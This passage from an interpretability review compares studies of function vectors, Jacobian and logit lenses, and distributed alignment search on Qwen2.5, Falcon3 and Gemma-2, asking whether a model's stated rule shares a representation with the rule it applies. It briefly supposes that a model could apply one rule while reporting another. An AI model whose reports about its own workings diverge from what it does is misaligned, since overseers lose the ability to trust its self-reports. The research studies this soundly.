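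The study concludes that Gemma-2's vectors show no preference for answers already seen and encode the task without storing the examples. The past-tense figures fit this, since the unseen answers rank higher. The figures for capitals fit less well, because seen answers still rank highest, followed by test answers and then other capitals. Each group contains only 10 to 15 words, so a few well-known cities could account for a difference this small. It seems safer to say that the preference is weaker and less consistent in Gemma-2 than in GPT-2.

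Even if GPT-2 could put its vector into words, the vector would be of limited use for stating the rule. It narrows the answer to capital cities but doesn't tie the city to the country in the query. A model that described it accurately might say that the second word is always a capital, but not that it is the capital of the first. Individual prompts gave more specific results. For "Sweden", one head's output ranked "Stockholm" first, while another's mainly favoured words like "Swedish". But these are parts of the answer to one query, and they disappear in the averaging that makes the vector reusable.

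The study ranked answers rather than names for the task, such as "capital" or "past", so it is still unknown whether the Jacobian lens would find those names in a function vector more reliably than the logit lens does.

### A reported colour and a conclusion that ignores it

Steele and colleagues tested more directly whether reporting and use are separate. Their prompts give an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. The model then has to state the colour or say who gets the object. Qwen2.5-3B followed the rule perfectly.

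They used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions R while leaving the model unchanged. The method replaces only the part of a state h that lies along those directions, taking the new part from a run on another prompt, the donor:

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_donor − h)

Training adjusts R until the model gives the donor's answer. The researchers trained one set of directions to change the reported colour and another to change the recipient, then measured the effect of each on both answers:

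| Directions trained on | Qwen: colour changes | Qwen: recipient changes | Falcon3: colour changes | Falcon3: recipient changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

With the first set, Qwen could report that the cup was red and still give it to Anna, as if it were blue. The two sets of directions were also nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3-3B, where 1 would mean identical directions. Pythia-2.8B applied the sorting rule at close to chance, so its results could not show whether using the colour is separate from reporting it.

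The Falcon3 result is much weaker than the Qwen result, because changing Falcon3's reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. Each figure comes from a single training run on 240 new items, so it is hard to know how much the figures would vary. In another experiment in the same paper, replacing the part of the state along one random direction changed Qwen's answer 58% of the time. Similar side effects could therefore account for some of the partial effects in the table, but they would not easily explain the 0% in Qwen.

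The intervention also took place at different depths in the two models, at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen and layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3. The clean separation appeared in Qwen, close to the output, where a model may already have prepared different answers for different purposes. The two answers depended on each other more in Falcon3, at a middle layer. Testing several depths in one model would better separate the effect of depth from other differences between the models.

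Another possible reading of the Qwen result is that the directions trained on the recipient carry "Anna" or "Ben" rather than the colour that the rule uses. If the model has already applied the rule by that point, the experiment separates the colour from a conclusion drawn from it, which is less surprising than two separate representations of the colour. Donor prompts with the sorting rule reversed, like the swapped-label donors of Thavarasa and Sukumar, could distinguish the two readings. If a donor with a red cup under the reversed rule makes the model choose Ben, the directions carry the colour, and if the model chooses Anna, they carry the recipient.

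Most importantly, the experiment concerns the input to a rule rather than the rule itself. The colour corresponds to "happy" in "happy →", and the sorting rule corresponds to "give the opposite". The prompt stated the sorting rule, so Qwen never had to infer it, and the researchers never asked Qwen to state it. The result makes it more plausible that a model could apply one version of a rule and report another, but it doesn't show a model doing so.

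### How both findings could be right

The two studies do conflict on one point. Applying a sorting rule from the prompt to a colour resembles naming an author who wrote in the language of a passage. So, based on the J-space experiments, changing the model's representation of the colour should change both the reported colour and the recipient. In Qwen, changing the directions for the report did not change the recipient.

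Depth is one plausible explanation. In the experiment with France, early and late layers played different parts in naming a word and avoiding it, even though both tasks used the same word direction. Perhaps both answers in Qwen start from a shared representation of "blue" in the middle layers and have separate forms by layer 34. Training could also favour narrow directions, because it rewards any set of directions that changes the reported colour, whether or not other computations use them. By contrast, the Jacobian lens averages over many contexts, so it tends to favour directions with a general effect on words.

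Model size might matter as well. Qwen2.5-3B is probably far smaller than any of the Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space changes with scale. Steele and colleagues found more sharing in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. In that model, a value stated in the text and a value the model had to infer shared three directions, and directions trained on one partly controlled the other.

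This would be fairly easy to check, because the Jacobian lens code is public and works on open models. Researchers could swap "blue" for "red" in Qwen at several depths and score both answers. If the swap changes both answers in the middle layers but only the reported colour near the end, the studies agree. If it never changes the recipient, the J-space is less of a common source for the two answers in small models than it appears to be in Claude.

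### The swap that nobody has reported

No published study appears to have swapped or disabled a task vector or function vector while leaving the demonstrations in place, and then scored the rule the model states. Each experiment above covers part of that test.

The Spanish passage shows that a report can follow an internal change even when that change contradicts the text. This removes one possible objection to the shared-vector account, that a model would always go back to the text. However, the change was to a word direction close to the report, and a passage's language is a property of the text rather than an operation the model performs on a query. Concept injection shows that attention can carry an inserted state to a later report, but that state had no role in any task. The choice between repeating and switching involves something like an operation, but the researchers scored only the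 behaviour for that choice. Steele and colleagues scored both behaviour and report, but for a value that the prompt supplied along with the rule.

None of these can substitute for a vector that the model has built from demonstrations, because such a vector may lie mostly outside the J-space. A result from Todd and colleagues hints at this. They found that a vector rebuilt to favour the antonym vector's top 100 words almost never produced an antonym, so the original vector's effect may have little to do with the words it promotes.

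The method that Gurnee and colleagues used on concepts suggests a way to test whether reporting and using a rule share a representation. An experimenter could split a synonym vector into its J-space part and the rest, v = v_J + v_rest, and insert each part at the arrows of an antonym prompt in place of the matching part of the antonym vector. If v_rest turns the completions into synonyms while the model still states "opposites", and v_J changes the stated rule but not the completions, then different parts of the vector control the completions and the stated rule. The shared-vector account would be right that the stated rule comes from the vector, but wrong that it comes from the part that drives the task.
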